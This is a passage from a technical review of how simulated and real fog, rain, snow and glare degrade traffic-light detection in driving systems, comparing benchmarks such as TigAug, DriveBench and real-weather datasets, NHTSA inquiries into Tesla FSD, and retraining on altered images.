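These averages include rotated signals and blurred images, so they do not isolate the effect of weather on each detector. The overall figure of 39.8% is the unweighted average of the eight losses in the last column. SSD on Bosch therefore counts as much as YOLOv5 on LISA, although SSD's accuracy on Bosch was only 0.057 before the images were altered.

### The weather results

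The four weather effects reduced mAP by an average of 42.6%, compared with 41.8% for the camera faults and 36.5% for the edits to the lights. Fog was the most harmful weather effect, with an average loss of 50.3%.

Lu and colleagues chart the results for rain, snow and lens flare without printing the numbers, but the averages they report limit what those numbers can be. The average loss across the four effects is 42.6% and the loss from fog is 50.3%, so the other three must average about 40%. None of the three can exceed fog's 50.3%, so each must be at least about 19.5%. Rain, snow and flare could all be close to 40%, or one could be fairly mild and the other two almost as harmful as fog.

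The shrinking test made each light about a fifth smaller, as if the camera were 25% farther away, and reduced the detectors' mAP by 17.1%. Fog reduced it by about three times as much.

Lu and colleagues conclude that detectors make more errors under weather and camera effects than under changes to the lights themselves. The average accuracy losses only weakly support this, because they depend on how strong each change was. Motion blur reduced accuracy by 63.5%, more than any weather effect, but it spread each point over as many as 15 pixels, and the median light in the Bosch training set is less than nine pixels wide. With a gentler blur, the average loss from camera effects might have been well below that from changes to the lights. Rotation was the most harmful of all twelve changes, reducing accuracy by 63.9%.

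### Fog losses from 6% to 85%

Losses in fog varied widely between detectors. Faster R-CNN on LISA fell from 0.459 to 0.071, a loss of 85%, while YOLOX on Bosch fell from 0.220 to 0.207, a loss of 6%. Given the overall average for fog, the other six detectors must have lost about 52% on average.

Faster R-CNN lost more points to fog on LISA than to any other change on either dataset. For YOLOX, fog on Bosch caused the smallest loss. Testing only one detector on one dataset could therefore make fog look like the most or the least harmful of the twelve changes.

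Lu and colleagues do not explain the difference. YOLOX may have already missed most of the difficult Bosch lights in clear images, so the ones it did find would be mainly large and bright, and these stay visible when fog removes two thirds of the contrast. But this does not explain why the other changes, including a modest reduction in size, did more harm. The result could also be partly chance, because Lu and colleagues trained each detector type only once per dataset on unaltered images. Training YOLOX again and generating new fog patterns would help show whether it was.

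*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) tested general object detectors and released the *imagecorruptions* package. It found that the size of a change in pixel values did not reliably predict how much accuracy detectors lost. Fog changes nearly every pixel but preserves local structure, whereas a kind of noise that alters only a few pixels can cause a drastic loss. Fog may affect small lights differently from larger objects.

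Fog may have been so harmful in most of the traffic light tests because the fog overlay reduces colour differences. A detector can recognise a faded car by its outline, but it needs colour to tell a red lamp from a green one. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Missed lights, wrong states and tail lights

The detectors made three kinds of error under weather and camera effects, and Lu and colleagues give an example of each. In one, an image with lens flare, the detector finds one of two green signals and misses the other. In another, with simulated rain, it finds all three real signals but also reports a car's rear light as a fourth, red signal.

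The snow example is the most worrying. The original image contains a red left-turn signal beside a green signal. With snow added, the detector classifies both as green. A vehicle that relied on this output could turn left across oncoming traffic.

*Snowy Scenes, Clear Detections* (2024), like *TigAug*, found vehicle lights being mistaken for signals. YOLOv8, a later detector in the same family as YOLOv5, took bus lights for traffic lights in photographs of heavy traffic and snowfall. A false red light like this could make a vehicle brake needlessly and cause a rear-end collision.

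The mAP losses do not show how common each type of error was, because reporting a red signal as green lowers mAP about as much as reading the signal correctly but misplacing its box. A table comparing each signal's true and reported states would show how often red was reported as green, but the paper does not include one. The 50.3% loss in fog could come almost entirely from missed lights and misplaced boxes, or it could include a substantial number of false greens.

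Rare states also have a large influence on mAP, because mAP averages over states, not individual lights. In *Fourier Domain Adaptation for Traffic Light Detection in Adverse Weather* (2024), Gakhar, Guha and colleagues found yellow lights in only 2.88% of the LISA images they used. A detector that distinguished only red, yellow and green could still lose a third of its mAP by failing on yellow lights.

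### Why one strength is not enough

Lu and colleagues tested each effect at only one strength and acknowledge that their results might not hold at others. Michaelis and colleagues measured how losses grow with fog density. They trained Faster R-CNN on clear Cityscapes images and tested it on three densities of Foggy Cityscapes, whose fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. The optical ranges below follow from the fog settings, and the scores are average precision on a scale of 0 to 100.

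| Fog | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | – |
| 600 m optical range | 30.2 | 17% |
| 300 m | 25.1 | 31% |
| 150 m | 18.7 | 49% |

The boxes in this test mark people and vehicles, so the percentages do not apply to traffic lights, but the pattern is still useful. Faster R-CNN lost a sixth of its score in fog with 600 m visibility, which many drivers would hardly notice, and the losses grew steadily as the fog thickened. With a similar series for traffic lights, an engineer could determine at what fog density a vehicle should slow down or stop relying on its camera.

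### Low starting scores

The Bosch detectors performed poorly even without simulated weather. The best, YOLOv5, scored 0.283, and SSD scored 0.057. The small size of the lights and the strict overlap thresholds probably explain part of this, but the scores are still a poor basis for judging how weather affects a detector that works well.

Percentages make small losses look large when the starting score is low. SSD lost an average of 0.020 on Bosch, or 35.4%. YOLOv5 lost a smaller percentage on LISA, 31.4%, but its score fell by 0.193, almost ten times as much as SSD's. When Lu and colleagues retrained SSD with some altered images, its score on unaltered Bosch images changed by 0.008 on average. That is more than the 0.005 SSD lost to underexposure, so a loss that small is not good evidence that the simulated condition reduced accuracy.

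Starting scores affect comparisons between good detectors too. Michaelis and colleagues tested several detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with 15 kinds of image damage at five severities. They tested versions of Faster R-CNN with different image networks, which extract features from the picture. On the same scale of 0 to 100, the weakest version fell from 36.3 to 18.2 and the strongest from 41.3 to 23.4. Both lost about 18 points, as did Hybrid Task Cascade, then the leading detector, which fell from 50.6 to 32.7.

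Hybrid Task Cascade lost 35% of its accuracy in simulated weather, compared with 50% for the weakest Faster R-CNN, although it lost at least as many points. Both measures are valid, but a report that gives only the percentage can make a detector seem resistant to weather when it is just more accurate in every condition.

The LISA results partly fit this pattern. YOLOv5 lost 0.193 and YOLOX lost 0.198. Faster R-CNN started much lower and lost 0.247, so its loss was larger than theirs in both absolute and percentage terms. SSD lost a larger percentage than the two YOLO detectors but less in absolute terms.

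Object size probably matters as well. Michaelis and colleagues found that on damaged images, the same version of Faster R-CNN kept 50% of its score on COCO but only 33% on Cityscapes, which has many small objects. These averages cover noise, blur and digital faults as well as weather, and the two datasets differ in other ways. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that detectors lose as little accuracy on traffic lights as on cars when images are damaged.

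### Old detectors and single images

The four detectors were already established when Lu and colleagues first released their work in February 2023. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015 and SSD from 2016. The results therefore don't show the best score a detector could reach in late 2026. Lu and colleagues argue that the consistent results across four detectors suggest the findings apply to others. All four detectors got worse, but the size of the loss in fog varied by a factor of 14.

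Lu and colleagues do not say whether they kept all the frames from each LISA video sequence together when they divided the images into training and test sets. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so if frames from the same approach to an intersection were in both sets, the detectors were tested on images nearly identical to ones they had been trained on. Their scores on the unaltered images would then be higher than they would be on a new street.

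The software also added weather only to images with traffic lights, so the test could not measure how often rain or flare produces a false red light on a road without them, where most driving takes place. It could still catch a detector that mistook a tail light for a signal at an intersection with real signals.

Finally, mAP treats each image separately, but a vehicle sees many frames as it approaches a signal. Suppose a detector finds a light in 60% of frames and its misses are independent. The chance of missing the light in ten consecutive frames is about one in 10,000. Misses caused by individual snowflakes might be nearly independent, but misses caused by fog would not be, because fog changes little between frames. The same loss in mAP could therefore be much more serious in fog than in snow.

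### Other tests on traffic lights

In the Korean study *Metamorphic Test-Based Robustness Evaluation of Object Detection Models in Safety Critical Systems*, Suh, Lee and colleagues used a different scoring method and trained separate YOLOv5 detectors for traffic lights, pedestrians and road signs. They trained the traffic light detector on 18,000 examples, and it reached an mAP of 98.2% on unaltered images.

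The researchers then applied eleven alterations: rotation in two directions, tilt in four, blur, darkness with noise, rain, snow and lens flare. They gave the detector one point whenever its result for an altered image matched its result for the original. They repeated the test 100 times, each time with 50 randomly chosen images, and averaged the results:

robustness = matching results / all altered images tested

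The traffic light detector scored 86.09%, the road sign detector 36.87%, and the pedestrian detector 35.8%. The pedestrian detector had an mAP of 93.2%, so good performance on ordinary images did not guarantee stable performance on altered ones.

Suh and colleagues tested a traffic light detector in simulated rain, snow and flare, and snow did the most harm. They did not test fog, so this is consistent with the finding in *TigAug* that fog was worst. They applied each effect at five strengths but do not explain how they combined the five results into a single match or mismatch.

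The 86.09% is an average over eleven alterations, only three of which imitate weather or flare. If every mismatch had come from those three, the detector would have kept its answer in only about 49% of the weather and flare tests. The true figure could be much higher, but it can't be calculated from the overall average.

The 86.09% figure is the share of results that did not change, while *TigAug*'s 42.6% loss is a fall in mAP, so comparing them does not show that the Korean detector was three times as robust. Suh and colleagues do not say how closely two boxes had to agree to count as a match, or whether the detector named the signal's colour. Their 95% confidence interval, 85.56% to 86.61%, is narrow because they drew so many samples from the same test set. It does not show how the detector would perform with another camera or a different simulation of snow.

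Gakhar and colleagues tested newer detectors on traffic lights and reported results by colour. They combined LISA with a Chinese dataset from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, kept only red, yellow and green lights, and added artificial rain and fog. Their rain streaks were 50 to 60 pixels long, 3 pixels thick and 70% opaque, much shorter and bolder than those in *TigAug*. The paper's 2025 supplement gives the scores of four detectors trained only on clear images.

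| Detector | Precision | Recall | mAP at 0.50 overlap | mAP over ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 0.856 | 0.682 | 0.766 | 0.481 |
| YOLOv6m | 0.820 | 0.757 | 0.809 | 0.520 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.887 | 0.804 | 0.873 | 0.564 |
| YOLOv10n | 0.860 | 0.691 | 0.774 | 0.460 |

The supplement's tables have no clear-weather scores for these detectors, so they don't show how much accuracy the detectors lost in rain and fog. All four detectors missed lights more often than they made false detections. YOLOv5m, for example, missed 32% of the lights, while 14% of its detections were wrong.

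The most dangerous error is reporting a red light as green. At the confidence cut-off used in the test, between 11% and 13% of the detectors' "green" reports were wrong. These errors include tail lights, duplicates and misplaced boxes as well as red lights, so red lights made up at most 13% of the "green" reports. Their true share is probably much lower, but even 1% would matter at a busy intersection.

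YOLOv8m did best on all four measures. YOLOv10n, the newest model, had the lowest score over ten thresholds, but this does not mean that newer designs are worse, because it is the smallest version of YOLOv10 and the other three models were medium-sized.

### When a small loss is a bad sign

Recent driving research has moved towards vision-language models, which take images and text as input and can answer questions about a scene or plan a route through it. DriveBench, a test from *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), gives reason to doubt the strong resistance to bad weather that some of these models appear to have.

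DriveBench contains 1,261 questions across four kinds of driving task and tests models on clean images and on images damaged in various ways. Most of the models scored about as well on damaged images as on clean ones, and many showed no clear loss when they received no image. The researchers suggest that the models usually gave the most common answer, such as "going ahead", without using the image. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also interprets the DriveBench results as heavy reliance on language patterns when the image is poor.

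Suppose the correct answer is "keep going" in 80 of 100 test scenes. A vision-language model that always gives this answer scores 80% in clear weather, in thick fog and with a blank image. It loses no accuracy in bad weather, even though it would run every red light. A detector cannot pass *TigAug* this way, because it has to put a box around each signal. Tests of vision-language models therefore need a comparison run without images, and their results for red lights should be reported separately.

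Later tests score the driving path a model plans. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) added four weather and lighting effects to 12,146 driving scenes. One model, AutoVLA, lost an average of 19.02 points out of 100, mostly in fog and snow, while another, DriveBase+, lost 2.36. The models also ranked differently than they had under the benchmark's main set of image changes, so a model that does well on one set may not do well on another.

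*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) tests driving models with fog and snow from imgaug at severities 1, 3 and 5, a range of strengths that *TigAug* lacks. But neither benchmark's driving results can replace a test of how well a model reads traffic lights. A model may plan a good path because the car ahead has stopped, even if fog hides the red light completely.

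## What happens in real weather?

Very few researchers have scored traffic light detection separately in photographs of real bad weather. The best such test covers only rain and measures whether a detector finds a light, not whether it identifies the colour. For fog, snow and sun glare, most of the evidence is about cars, people and road signs.

### Traffic lights in real rain

Hnewa and Radha (2020), in *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles*, used BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving clips with one labelled frame from each. Each frame has a weather tag, but some tagged as rainy show clear or cloudy weather, so Hnewa and Radha picked out the rainy ones by hand. They trained two detectors on clear-weather frames containing 26,002 traffic lights, then tested them on 4,239 lights in clear weather and 4,246 in rain. The scores are average precision at an overlap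 of 0.50, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Object | Faster R-CNN, clear | Faster R-CNN, rain | Loss | YOLOv3, clear | YOLOv3, rain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 26.07 | 20.52 | 21% | 46.22 | 41.07 | 11% |
| Pedestrians | 40.99 | 32.58 | 21% | 37.12 | 32.07 | 14% |
| Traffic signs | 38.12 | 35.04 | 8% | 50.56 | 50.27 | 1% |
| Vehicles | 72.61 | 67.84 | 7% | 76.57 | 74.15 | 3% |

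Real rain makes detectors miss traffic lights, and their scores fall by a much larger share on lights than on vehicles. Hnewa and Radha suggest that vehicles are large enough in the image to stay recognisable when raindrops cover part of them. They attribute the small loss on signs to reflective materials. That explanation works better at night than by day, because the materials mainly reflect headlight beams back towards the vehicle.

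The real losses look mild next to those in *TigAug*, where simulated rain must have reduced the detectors' mAP by at least 19.5% on average. But the two tests differ in ways that would make the real losses smaller. Hnewa and Radha used one lenient overlap threshold, so a slightly shifted box did not lower the score. They also treated all traffic lights as one class, so mistaking a red light for a green one would still count as correct. And they had no rainfall measurements for their rainy frames, many of which could show only drizzle.

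The clear and rainy frames also show different streets. If the rainy frames contain more distant lights, rain did not cause all of the loss. Both detectors are old, and repeating the test with current ones would take little work because the images and labels already exist.

### Where results for signals are missing

*Blind Spots in Autonomous Vision* (Kwan, 2025), a student report from Capilano University in Canada, counts colour errors. Kwan trained YOLOv8 on 900 public images of traffic lights and tested it on 99 images each of rain, snow and fog. The mAP at 0.50 overlap was 0.599 in clear weather. It was 64% lower in snow (0.217), 74% lower in fog (0.158) and 78% lower in rain (0.129).

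These large losses deserve little weight. Kwan describes no separate clear-weather test set, so the clear score probably comes from the 151 validation images, which come from the same collection as the training images. The bad-weather images come from a different collection, and a detector trained on only 900 images might do badly on any new collection. Yellow lights also lowered the averages. Kwan had 58 examples of yellow lights and more than 600 of red, and the detector scored 0.018 on yellow lights in snow.

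Kwan's explanation for the poor result in rain is that wet roads reflect the signals, and the detector may mistake the reflections for real lights. Kwan does not report how often this happened, but adding a rain overlay to an image of a dry street cannot test for it. In fog, the main problem was missed lights, with a recall of only 0.184.

*Snowy Scenes,Clear Detections* uses 50 web photographs each of snow, rain, fog, smog and smoke. Its detector, trained on ordinary Bosch images, did not find every light in thick fog and smog. The paper shows examples but gives no score for any of the five conditions.

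Datasets made specifically for traffic lights have not filled the gap. *TLD-READY* (2024), a study of detectors trained on several of these datasets, sorted the lights in the DriveU dataset into 19 classes by colour and arrow. It discarded lights whose state or arrow was labelled "unknown". That makes sense for training a colour classifier, but it may also remove the lights that bad weather made unreadable.

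The closest dataset for sun glare is GLARE, which contains traffic signs. According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the glare in GLARE's images is mostly in the sky, not on the signs. Traffic lights often hang against the sky, so glare there might affect their detection more than that of roadside signs. Each image also has only one labeled sign, although many show several, so a detector that correctly found a second sign could lose points for it.

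*How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a test scene that includes traffic lights. The researchers ran YOLOv5 on the scene under even lighting and used its detections as the correct answers for the images with glare. This is a metamorphic relation with real glare instead of simulated flare. They measured how well the boxes overlapped, which does not show whether the detector identified a signal's colour.

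No published test of traffic light detection in real fog, snow or sun glare appears to use a sample as large as Hnewa and Radha's.

### Vehicles and people in fog, rain and snow

A larger real-weather test covered cars, buses, trucks and people, but not traffic lights. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime frames from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a separate collection of photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The table gives the range of drops in mAP at 0.50 overlap across the five detectors.

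| Condition | Test images | Loss, all four classes | Loss, people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% | 9–13% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% | 21–27% |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% | 1–11% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% | 35–49% |

The seemingly good result in fog depends heavily on 23 buses. For YOLO11m, one of the five detectors, the score for people fell from 0.639 to 0.573 in fog, while the score for buses rose from 0.623 to 0.693. Each class counts for a quarter of the average, so the gain on 23 buses outweighed the loss on 238 people. The formula Mahin and colleagues use for losses also counts any gain as a loss of zero.

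Results for people probably predict results for traffic lights better than results for buses do, because Hnewa and Radha's detectors lost similar shares of their scores on people and traffic lights. By that analogy, a detector might lose around a tenth of its score on lights in real fog and around a quarter in rain. The analogy is weak because a person, unlike a traffic light, gives off no light and has no colour that the detector must name. The large losses at night may not apply to traffic lights, because they are lit.

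Mahin and colleagues also checked whether the detectors' confidence matched how often they were right. For the three YOLO detectors, the average gap between the two stayed below 0.03 in every condition. For Faster R-CNN, it grew from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and for DETR, which uses a different kind of network, it grew from 0.44 to 0.55. Developers whose vehicles use confidence to discard doubtful readings would therefore need to check this gap for their own detector. These figures don't measure confusion between red and green.

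Simulated fog has usually lowered scores more than the real fog in ACDC. Even the thinnest simulated fog that Michaelis and colleagues tested lowered Faster R-CNN's score by a sixth. In *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, six detectors got steadily worse as simulated fog thickened, while simulated rain had a more erratic effect.

The fog in ACDC may be thin, or the labelled objects may be close to the camera. Mahin and colleagues give no optical range, so their result cannot show that the simulations are too harsh. Fog had a larger effect in other measurements. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) compared a camera detector's performance in dry air, fog, light rain and heavy rain, and found that fog clearly reduced it. Fog also produced the blurriest daytime images and the brightest images by day and at night, as the airlight formula would suggest.

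### Why signs can do better in snow

*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a camera with lidar and follows each road sign from frame to frame. In 221,068 driving sequences from the chip company Qualcomm, the system missed 0.49% of signs overall.

| Weather | Sequences | Signs missed |
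|---|---|---|
| Clear | 176,238 | 0.52% |
| Light rain | 26,898 | 0.38% |
| Moderate rain | 5,265 | 0.34% |
| Heavy rain | 1,271 | 0.44% |
| Light snow | 4,182 | 0.36% |
| Heavy snow | 2,046 | 0.27% |
| Fog | 1,629 | 0.72% |

Four other categories (haze, thunderstorms, violent rain and hail) have fewer than 100 sequences each, and Lazar and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from the rarest.

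The system missed about half as many signs in heavy snow as in clear weather. Lazar and colleagues suggest this is because vehicles travel more slowly in bad weather, so the system gets more frames of each sign. A vehicle covers the last 200 m before a sign in 7.2 seconds at 100 km/h and 14.4 seconds at 50 km/h, so the camera captures twice as many frames at the lower speed.

They did not test this by comparing sequences at equal speed. Road type could also explain part of the difference, because the system missed 1.16% of signs on highways and only 0.32% in towns. If more of the snow sequences came from towns, snow would look harmless for that reason alone. Still, the result is a useful warning about single-image tests, because a detector can do worse on each frame in snow and yet miss fewer signs over a whole approach.

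Traffic lights would benefit less than signs from the extra frames. One good view of a sign at any distance is enough because the sign does not change, but a signal may turn red after the vehicle has detected it as green, and only the latest frames show that. Lidar also helps detect signs, which reflect its pulses strongly, but it cannot detect a lamp's colour. Even for signs, it raised the detector's average precision only from 0.62 to 0.65.

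Fog was the exception, and the system missed more signs in it than in clear weather. Lazar and colleagues point out that fog degrades both sensors, since droplets also scatter the lidar's light back to it. The system may have missed more signs in fog than were counted, because fog could also hide signs from the annotators. Lazar and colleagues note a similar problem at night, when annotators have trouble verifying distant signs and the system's misses can go uncounted.

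### Can a model tell that its view is poor?

A vehicle can handle an unreadable signal more safely if its software recognises that the view is poor. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability in vision-language models. It contains more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about roughly 1,300 test frames from real driving in normal weather, rain, sleet, snow and fog. One type of question asks whether a given object is fully, partly or not at all observable by the camera, the lidar or the radar.

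Most models did poorly on these questions. GPT-5 answered 43.6% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.5%, compared with about 33% for guessing among three levels. Newer models have since replaced both. Yan and colleagues report that scores fall in bad weather, but their figures for these two models are mixed. GPT-5 scored 39.6% in normal weather and 53.6% in sleet, and Gemini did slightly better in fog than in normal weather.

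The same models usually chose a cautious action when visibility was poor, GPT-5 in 92.2% of cases and Gemini in 99.8%. But a cautious choice does not prove that a model noticed the fog. Qwen3VL-8B, a smaller open model, chose the cautious action 99.5% of the time although it judged observability correctly only 13.5% of the time.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped refine the labels and questions, which may have favoured it, although people checked the questions afterwards. None of the question types involves reading a traffic light. A model could correctly report that a car ahead is only partly visible and still assign high confidence to the colour of a barely visible signal.

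### What would count as a successful prediction?

Simulated weather that isn't accurate in every respect could still help an engineer choose between two detectors, as long as it shows which will do better in real fog. To decide how thick the fog must be before a vehicle slows down, the engineer also needs to know how much the fog worsens detection.

Mahin and colleagues' five detectors form ten pairs. In nine of them, the detector with the higher score in clear weather also had the higher average score over fog, rain, snow and night. The exception was Faster R-CNN, which overtook YOLOv8n. A tester could therefore get nearly the whole order right from clear-weather scores, without simulating any weather. A simulator is worth using to rank detectors only if it predicts their order better than those scores do.

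Predicting which detector will lose the largest share of its score is harder, and even tests in real weather give conflicting results. In Hnewa and Radha's rain test, Faster R-CNN lost about twice as large a share as YOLOv3, both on traffic lights and overall. In Mahin and colleagues' rain test, Faster R-CNN lost the smallest share of the five detectors. The tests used different versions of YOLO and different objects, but a simulator could still match only one of these results.

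The tests do not agree on the most harmful weather either.

| Test | Weather | Objects | Most to least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Simulated | Traffic lights | Fog first, order of rain and snow not given |
| Kwan | Photographs | Traffic lights | Rain, fog, snow |
| Mahin and colleagues | Photographs | Vehicles and people | Rain and snow, then fog |
| Lazar and colleagues | Driving sequences | Road signs | Fog, rain, snow |

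Few studies test the same model in both simulated and real weather. Hnewa and Radha did not test their detectors on simulated rain because they considered it unrealistic, so their results don't show how much it differs from real rain. They did train detectors on clear frames to which a neural network had added rain, and then tested them on real rain. For traffic lights, this lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 20.52 to 18.85 and barely changed YOLOv3's, from 41.07 to 41.18. Evidently, either the generated rain lacked something that matters for detecting lights, or the network damaged the lights while adding the rain.

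*ObsDriveBench* allows a more direct comparison of simulated and real rain. Yan and colleagues created ObsDrive by giving a vision-language model, Qwen2.5VL-7B, extra training in normal and bad weather. With camera images alone, ObsDrive beat the original model by 0.3 to 1.4 points on all four kinds of driving task in DriveBench's simulated rain, but in real rain it scored 54.29 and the original scored 55.92. The gaps are small and the two tests use different questions, so this one reversal does not prove that simulated rain misleads in general.

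Simulated and real-weather tests also differ in their labels. Lights hidden by simulated fog keep their labels, but a person labeling a photograph of real fog can mark only the lights they can see, unless they have a clear view of the same place to consult. Real-weather tests may therefore show smaller losses partly because they leave out the hardest lights.

A fair comparison of real and simulated fog would need the same signals in both. A fixed camera at an intersection could photograph them in clear air and in fog, with a visibility meter beside it. Software could then add fog of the measured visibility to clear photographs in which each signal shows the same colour as in the foggy ones. Researchers could compare the detector's results for each light in the real and simulated fog.

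A simulation could predict the total number of failures correctly but be wrong about which lights fail. Suppose a detector reads 200 lights correctly in clear air, then fails on 40 of them in real fog and on 40 in simulated fog. The totals match, but if only 10 lights are in both groups, the simulation has hardly predicted which lights fail, because two random groups of 40 would share 8 on average. The comparison should also count missed lights and wrong colours separately, since a simulator might predict missed lights well and wrong colours badly.

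### Tesla and the US safety regulator

Crashes could in principle show whether weather makes automated systems miss signals on real roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has opened two relevant inquiries into Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA says FSD "relies exclusively on vision-based cameras" and plans its path partly based on traffic control devices, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

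NHTSA opened its inquiry into poor visibility on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. It upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, on 18 March 2026, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The main question is whether FSD detects that its view has deteriorated and warns the driver in time to respond.

Just Auto reports that NHTSA had linked nine incidents to the problem, one of them fatal, and was examining six more crashes. In several, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis indicated that a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

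A Tesla using FSD struck and killed a 71-year-old woman on an Arizona highway in November 2023, according to the Chinese report IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026). She had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier crash in sun glare. The report does not mention a traffic signal.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a further request for information, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), the request had 24 items and answers were due by 12 August. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned FSD's visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. The inquiry still appeared to be open in early December 2026.

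The red-light inquiry began in October 2025 and covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA listed 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. These totals also include incidents in which vehicles drove against the direction of traffic. Carrier Management (2025) reports that in six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered an intersection against a red light and hit another vehicle. A driver in Houston complained in 2024 that FSD was "not recognizing traffic signals".

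That complaint is a driver's impression. A vehicle can also run a red light that its software has read correctly, if the software then plans the wrong manoeuvre. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) set out to examine whether FSD detects signals accurately and whether it responds to them properly. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion.

None of these published accounts links a missed signal to weather. The visibility cases involve vehicles and a pedestrian, and the accounts of the red-light cases don't mention fog, rain, snow or glare. Both inquiries concern the same driver assistance system, but that is no reason to assume a common cause. The crashes at snow-covered signals in Illinois were linked to weather, but humans were driving.

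The lack of a documented case is also weak evidence that the problem is rare. According to InsideEVs, the red-light reports come from owners' complaints, news stories and Tesla's crash reports, which may not record the weather. IT之家 reports that in the visibility inquiry, NHTSA found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. To establish a link, investigators would need the camera images from the approach, the signal state the software recorded and the colour the signal was actually showing.

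## What restores recognition, and what makes a missed signal less dangerous?

Training a detector on simulated weather greatly raises its score on other images with the same simulated weather. There is much less evidence that it helps in real weather, so a vehicle also needs ways to stay safe when its detector cannot read a signal.

### Retraining on altered images

Lu and colleagues retrained the detectors on the original training images plus a random 20% of each altered training set. For LISA, that meant up to about 4,800 extra images for each of the twelve kinds of change. The retrained detectors' mAP on altered test images was 67.5% higher on average.

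| Detector and dataset | mAP on original images, before | mAP on original images, after | Gain on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, LISA | 0.615 | 0.615 | 57.1% |
| YOLOX, LISA | 0.624 | 0.628 | 71.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, LISA | 0.459 | 0.443 | 115.5% |
| SSD, LISA | 0.315 | 0.326 | 76.8% |
| YOLOv5, Bosch | 0.283 | 0.292 | 60.1% |
| YOLOX, Bosch | 0.220 | 0.225 | 42.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, Bosch | 0.155 | 0.153 | 65.5% |
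| SSD, Bosch | 0.057 | 0.065 | 51.0% |

Scores on the original images hardly changed, so the extra training did little harm in ordinary conditions.

Fog training raised the score in fog by 193.5% on LISA and 59.6% on Bosch. The LISA figure is so high partly because Faster R-CNN had scored only 0.071 in fog before retraining. If retraining restored its original score of 0.459, its gain was 546%, which would account for 137 of the 193.5 points in the four-detector average.

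The overall 67.5% has a similar problem. YOLOv5 averaged 0.422 on the altered LISA images, and a 57.1% rise would take it to 0.663, well above its score on unaltered images. The reported gains are therefore probably averages of twelve separate percentages, so the alterations with the lowest starting scores affect them most.

Lu and colleagues also trained YOLOv5 on LISA with all twelve changes together. It scored 0.608 on the combined altered test images, up from about 0.416 and close to its 0.615 on ordinary images. This training took 36 hours on average, compared with 14 hours for one change.

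### Why the same simulator is not enough

These gains do not show that the detectors can handle real weather. Lu and colleagues used the same functions and settings for the training and test images, so a detector could improve by learning the quirks of one simulator.

The fog overlay fades near and distant red lamps equally, to a dull pink, and a retrained detector can learn to recognize that pink as red. But real fog can leave a distant lamp almost grey, and the training images contain no lamps that faded.

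A fairer test would train a detector on one simulator's fog and test it on another's, then on real fog. Hnewa and Radha tested in real rain and found that training on generated rain did not improve traffic light detection. They also tried domain adaptation, which trains the network on labelled clear images and unlabelled rainy ones so that its internal features are similar for both. In real rain, this raised Faster R-CNN's score for pedestrians from 32.58 to 34.89 but lowered its score for traffic lights from 20.52 to 19.24.

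Sakaridis and colleagues raised a detector's score for cars in real fog from 30.5 to 35.3 by training it further on simulated fog, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026). The test used only 33 photographs.

For traffic lights, Gakhar and colleagues used Fourier domain adaptation, which copies broad patterns of brightness and colour from bad-weather images onto clear ones. Training on the resulting images raised recall by an average of 19.9% and precision by 7.7%. The rain and fog in their bad-weather images were artificial, so, as with *TigAug*, it is unclear whether the gains would hold in real weather.

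Another concern is that many of the unnatural snow and fog images used for training contained hidden lights that were still labeled. Lu and colleagues found that leaving such images in the training set did not lower mAP, and concluded that developers can skip the manual check. Detectors trained with the unnatural images scored slightly higher on most of the uncleaned test sets.

That result could be partly due to guessing. Guessing raises scores on the uncleaned test images, but on a road it could produce a confident "green" at a red light. A developer could avoid this by labelling hidden lights "unknown" or excluding them from training.

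### When more weather training stops helping

*Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) examines what happens when developers keep adding weather training. It tests four versions of a detector that Oxford Brookes University's autonomous racing team uses to find the cones beside a track.

Researchers applied seven simulated effects (fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightening and darkening) to each of 100 photographs, strengthening one effect at a time in steps of 2.5% until the detector's output changed. They then averaged these failure points. The version without weather training failed at 83.9% of full strength on average, and the next version, trained with simulated weather, failed at 89.6%. After each of two further rounds of training, one with more simulated weather and one with real photographs of bad weather,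 the average was slightly below 89.6% but still above 83.9%.

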